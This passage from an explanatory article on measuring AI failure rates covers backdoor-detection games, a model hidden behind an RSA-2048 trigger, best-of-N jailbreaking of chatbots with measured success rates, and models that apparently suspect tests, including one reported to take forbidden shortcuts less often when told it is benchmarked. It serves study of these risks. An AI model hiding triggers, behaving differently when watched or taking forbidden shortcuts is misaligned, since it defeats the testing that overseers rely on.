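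A buyer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not help, because any network can be rewritten so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, as Goldwasser and colleagues show. Randomized smoothing works if the company's changes are much smaller than the noise, but a company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. The buyer could also demand proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. That proof would have to cover the random numbers too, because the company can plant the second backdoor by manipulating only those.

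### When a defender can recognize the trigger

It may be easier to recognize a trigger when it arrives than to find it in advance. ARC's researchers studied this possibility as a game in Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*:

1. The attacker chooses D and an honest model f from a given class of models.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger.
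3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to decide which.

The random trigger is essential. An attacker who could choose the trigger could hide the backdoor too easily.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's error rate is roughly proportional to ε times the class's VC dimension, up to 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a model for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

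The defender runs the suspect model on random inputs and trains a new model on its answers. f and f* differ on few or none of those inputs, so the new model mostly learns to imitate f. The defender repeats this several times. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect model on the input in question, that input is probably the trigger. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and ε = 10^-6, the proof gives an error rate of at most about 1.5%.

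Making the failure set smaller therefore makes a backdoor harder to find by random testing but, in this game, easier to recognize in use. The theorem has little practical use for large networks because their VC dimension is typically at least on the order of their number of weights. For a network with a trillion weights, ε would have to be far below 10^-12. The general method also takes exponential time.

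Christiano and colleagues describe another defence that applies the idea behind the Kε bound to models instead of inputs. The defender picks a random model h, favouring models that rarely disagree with the suspect one. Under the honest model, h has a probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m · (share of inputs on which h and f disagree)),

where P is a starting distribution over models and m controls how close h must be. Replacing f with f* makes no h more than exp(2mε) times as likely. With m = 100,000 and ε = 10^-6, that factor is 1.22. So even on the trigger, h is at most 22% more likely to differ from f than if the defender had received f. As in randomized smoothing, K stays small because the random choice comes after the attacker's move.

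When the defender has limited time, whether a defence exists depends on the class of models. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples, a fast defence exists. For the class of all reasonably small logical circuits, no fast defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker changes the model's answer only on the trigger, then scrambles the program with an obfuscator, which hides how it works without changing what it does. Even when given the trigger, a fast defender can do hardly better than a coin toss.

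Decision trees show how looking inside a model can help. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. If every input is equally likely, a leaf that takes k tests to reach receives a 2^-k share of them. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and ε is 2^-60. If f and f* differ on the trigger but on at most an ε share of all inputs, at least one of them must apply 30 or more tests to the trigger. An honest tree with 1,000 leaves does this on fewer than one random input in a million, so the defender can flag any input that takes 30 or more tests. This check takes no longer than running the tree once.

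ARC is interested in backdoors because an AI system might learn to behave well when it sees signs of training and badly otherwise. The game is an imperfect model of this because the trigger in a real system is not drawn at random. However, a developer can observe the whole training process, while the defender in the game cannot. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who knew the key used to build their obfuscated backdoor could easily detect it. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce that construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

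### The factors of RSA-2048

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, gives the example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. This 617-digit number is published, but nobody has made its factors public. The model can recognize them by multiplying them together and comparing the result with RSA-2048. Testers may understand exactly how the model works and still be unable to make it misbehave, because they would have to factor RSA-2048 first.

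A broader test distribution doesn't solve this problem. A program that generates random primes of the right size would produce one of the factors with a probability of about 10^-305. A cleverer program can't do much better unless it amounts to a way of factoring the number. If a program produced the factors once in a billion runs, someone could factor the number by running it a few billion times and checking each output by multiplication. So as long as factoring RSA-2048 is infeasible, every distribution that people can practically sample from must give the factors a negligible probability.

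This is also a problem for estimates based on a model's weights. A perfect estimator would give a failure probability so close to zero that it would fall within any reasonable tolerance. Training the model to lower that number would have almost no effect on the backdoor.

A tester who found RSA-2048 stored in the weights could replace it with a product of two known primes, enter those primes and watch the model misbehave. But a model could store the number in a scrambled form, or check for the factors in a way that is hard to recognize.

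Somebody may eventually publish the factors. In 2026, the engineer Eric Lu posted on X a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a smaller number from the same list. The previous record was RSA-250, in 2020, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. If a model's trigger had been the factors of RSA-260, the model would have passed every feasible test before Lu's post, and anyone could have triggered it afterwards by copying the post. Scientific American expects that ordinary computers won't be able to factor numbers the size of RSA-2048 for some time, but a large enough quantum computer could.

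### When a failure that nobody can find is harmless

A failure that nobody can find is sometimes no cause for worry. If a model misbehaves only when the hash of its input starts with 100 zeros, an attacker and a tester would each need about 2^100 attempts to find the failure. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic, ordinary users would take about 10^18 years to trigger it by chance.

The argument fails if someone has secret knowledge that makes the search easy. In the loan example, the bank can't find a failing input, but the company can produce one whenever it likes. A developer who trained a model on trusted data, with their own software and random numbers, has much better grounds for ruling out such secret knowledge than a customer who bought a finished model.

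It also fails if the trigger can become available later. The factors of RSA-2048 are one example, and a news report about an event that hasn't happened yet is a more ordinary one. The length of the deployment therefore matters. A failure that depends on the factors is harmless if the developer retires the model before anyone publishes them and nobody can still run a copy.

Even when neither problem applies, a tester needs evidence that finding a failure is hard for everyone. Cryptographers trust a hash function partly because many experts have spent years trying to break it. A newly trained network has no such record, and if its developer searches for a failure and finds none, someone else might still find one. Random tests would almost never find an error in the second version of the sphere classifier, which fails about once in 10^20 inputs, but anyone who can read its 500 coefficients can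 write down an input it gets wrong.

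## What attacks and stress tests have found

A few research groups have tested the same models with both random inputs and deliberate attacks. Their results show how well models that rarely fail on random inputs withstand deliberate attacks.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether the errors that attackers find are closer to an image than its error rate in Gaussian noise would suggest. If the boundary between right and wrong answers were flat, the error rate μ under noise of standard deviation σ would determine the distance to the nearest error:

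distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original photograph. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so the formula might not hold for them. To test this, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies of each test image, then used the network's gradients to search for the nearest error. They tested networks with ordinary training, training on noisy images, and adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack. For most images, the distance to the nearest error they found was close to the formula's prediction. The largest departures were in adversarially trained networks, where errors tended to be farther away than predicted.

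One example is a photograph of a panda. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. If the decision boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" error would be 0.246 away, and the search found one at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong answer, it found an image only 0.024 away that the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur. An estimate based on one type of error can therefore greatly overstate an image's safety margin.

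### Training for most perturbations

If a developer needs only a probabilistic claim, training against the worst possible perturbation may be wasteful. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (*Probabilistically Robust Learning*, 2022) instead trained networks to classify an image correctly under most perturbations. Their method draws random perturbations of each image and reduces the average loss on the worst few percent of them.

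They also proved, for a simple problem with two normally distributed classes, that this relaxation removes most of the loss in accuracy. If the classifier may fail on any fixed share of perturbations, however small, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows, but it doesn't shrink if no failures are allowed.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, where each pixel value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255.

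| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, random perturbations | Images correct under 99% of perturbations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
| Robey and colleagues | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The method gave the best results under random perturbations and kept nearly all the accuracy on unaltered images, but it did not protect against an attack.

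*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, reached a different conclusion about random noise. It evaluated 229 models on seven sets of images. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results, with noise drawn uniformly from a range around each pixel value. The attack column uses AutoAttack, the strongest attack tested.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Still correct, noise up to 0.03 | Still correct, noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under attack |
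|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also improves robustness to noise, while training for noise does little against attacks. But their noise results include only images that the network classified correctly without noise. Over all images, the ordinary network is right about 93% of the time with noise up to 0.03, and the adversarially trained one about 84%. With noise up to 0.12, the adversarially trained network does best whether or not the excluded images are counted.

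They also criticize Robey and colleagues for including images that the network misclassified even without noise. Excluding those images would raise the 88.6% in the earlier table to about 94% and the 82.3% to about 98%, reversing their order. Zhang and colleagues' count isolates the effect of the noise, but a claim about how often a deployed model fails should count every mistake, as Robey and colleagues do.

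### Repeated attempts on language models

Someone attacking a chatbot can send the same request many times and needs only one harmful reply. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly this works by sending up to 10,000 random variants of each of 159 harmful requests. They counted a request as broken once any variant got a harmful reply. People checked the replies an automatic judge had flagged.

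Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful replies to 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. With 100 variants of each request, at least one variant worked for 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 variants, for 78%. GPT-4o's rate was 50% with 100 variants, which cost about $9, and 89% with 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate rose from 0% on a single unaltered attempt to 50% with 10,000 variants. A variant that had worked once produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time when it was sent again. These models are now several generations old.

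For most models, the share of broken requests after N attempts roughly followed

−log(share broken) = aN^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model. Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 1,000 attempts on each text request and used it to predict the result at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points, but the predictions were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

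A power law is surprising because the chance that N independent attempts at a single request all fail shrinks exponentially with N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the slower decline comes from averaging over requests that vary widely in difficulty. Suppose attempts on three requests succeed 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. The chances that 100 attempts all fail are about 0%, 37% and 90%. After 1,000 attempts, the first two chances are close to zero and the third is about 37%. The hardest requests left at each stage keep the average from falling quickly. The paper also proves that the average follows a power law only if the set contains enough requests with success rates close to zero, and those rates are distributed in a particular pattern.

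Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used this explanation to forecast large attacks from small ones. They assume that the success rates of the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The unbroken share then falls in proportion to N^(−α) for large N, where α describes how common the very hard requests are. The forecast takes three steps:

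1. Make n attempts on every request and record the number of successes.
2. Fit the Beta distribution to these counts to get α.
3. Multiply the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α.

If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should survive 1,000.

They tested this on the same 159 requests with three attacks, two judges and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the results with a naive forecast that used the attack's success rate in the first 100 attempts on each request as its success rate for all later attempts. If all 100 attempts failed, the forecast gave later attempts a 0% chance of success. The table shows the share of requests that the random-variant attack had broken after 1,000 attempts.

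| Model and judge | Real share | Feng and colleagues' forecast | Naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, specialized classifier | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, general language model | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, specialized classifier | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general language model | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |

Across all twelve combinations, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive forecast. But nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, so a safety claim based on them would understate the risk. Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks depends on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random-variant attack did worse than a trained attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

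A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 is only a tenfold extrapolation. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) tested a hundredfold one, from 100 attempts to 10,000, on two small Qwen2.5 models with 400 requests. The exponent α rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000, so a curve with a fixed exponent tends to overstate how many requests will survive a long attack. Estimates of the surviving share from Feng and colleagues' method were typically off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9 on the two models, while those from Biroli's own five-parameter formula were off by a factor of about 1.2. Most of these attempts required access to the model's internals, so the results don't directly measure what an ordinary user could do.

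Biroli also explains why some earlier curves seemed to turn exponential at large budgets. In a finite test set, once every request but the hardest has almost certainly been broken, the curve shows only the chance that the hardest one is still unbroken, so the curve's shape depends on the size of the set. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports another way the Beta distribution can fail. One attack broke some requests on nearly every attempt and others very rarely, and no single Beta distribution could describe both groups.

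The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of curve. On the same replies, one of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. In a blind check, a person agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Biroli's formula extrapolated about equally well with either judge, but the absolute rates can't be read as rates of real harm.

False alarms also add up over repeated attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent unchanged requests many times. The test appeared to succeed on 100% of them when the checker only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review. The paper leaves open how many of the extra successes show a real weakness and how many are incoherent replies that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

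### The case against relying on certificates

Certificates cover every change to an input within a stated distance, so they don't depend on the tester trying as often or searching as well as an attacker. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in "Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security" that people may trust certificates too much.

Their main argument starts from the fact that wrong answers and altered images can have certificates too. In the extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, with the same 75% share of the vote, gets a certificate for every input but is useless. It follows, without any experiment, that an operator can't use the existence of a certificate to determine whether someone has tampered with an input.

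An attacker doesn't have to use the distance measure that the developer chose. Certificates based on Euclidean distance, for example, give much weaker protection against small changes to every pixel.

Another argument is that certificates can help attackers. A published radius shows where no successful change exists, so an attacker can search only outside that region. Cullen and colleagues cite their earlier work on such attacks and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

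Their broadest concern is that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other defenses. They compare this with differential privacy, a mathematical method of protecting personal data, where critics have warned that formal guarantees can become advertising. This is their least supported argument, since they present no study of companies harmed by relying on a certificate.

Cullen and colleagues discuss the best reply, which is that partial protection is still an improvement. They accept that if an attacker is limited to changes within the certified distance, the answer won't change. A certificate on an altered image also shows the minimum distance the attacker must have moved it. If the system answers wrongly with a radius of 1, and would have answered the original correctly, the attacker must have moved the image by at least 1. Knowing the radius doesn't help an attacker who has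 to stay inside it. These points support the theorem, but a developer still has to show that real attackers face the limit it assumes.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent language models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema criticizes the report for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark cut the rate at which it took forbidden shortcuts from 34% to 7%.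 If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, even a perfect sample of users' requests can give the wrong failure rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its safety case, the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

### Agreement with the geometry, and false comfort

Ford and colleagues measured how far noisy copies of test images were from the nearest error they could find. For all five networks, the median distance was close to the largest that the isoperimetric inequality allows at the network's error rate on noisy images. Moving errors much farther away would therefore require lowering that error rate.

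The same geometry helps explain the zeros in Zhang and colleagues' attack column. If an image fails only once in a million draws of noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, it would pass almost any random test. This noise has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so if the boundary is flat, an error lies 4.75 × 0.017, or about 0.08, away. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is a change of 0.0015 in each, a twentieth of the maximum noise. An attacker allowed to change each value by up to 0.03 would therefore have much more range than an error requires.

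The match is imperfect because the inequality applies to the noisy copies, not the original image. Ford and colleagues found one adversarially trained network for handwritten digits that resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but did no better on noisy images.

A weak attack can also make a network look more robust than it is. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network with Robey and colleagues' method, it classified 42% of images correctly under a 10-step gradient attack and 33% under a 20-step one, but none under a different attack. Ford and colleagues examined several published defenses that had seemed to work only because they made gradients useless to the attacker. None of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a noise test, which takes little compute, could have exposed them. Passing that test would not have shown that they resisted attacks, however, since Zhang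 and colleagues' noise-trained network did well in noise and still failed under every AutoAttack test.

The geometry of Gaussian noise offers little guidance for language models, and the most misleading failure rates came from tests with few attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.6% failure rate was accurate for one plain attempt, but the rate rose to 78% with 10,000 attempts. The curves for repeated attempts are misleading in the same way, because they only cover an attacker who never changes method. When Hughes and colleagues combined random variants with a second technique, the number of attempts needed to break 74% of requests fell from about 6,000 to 274.
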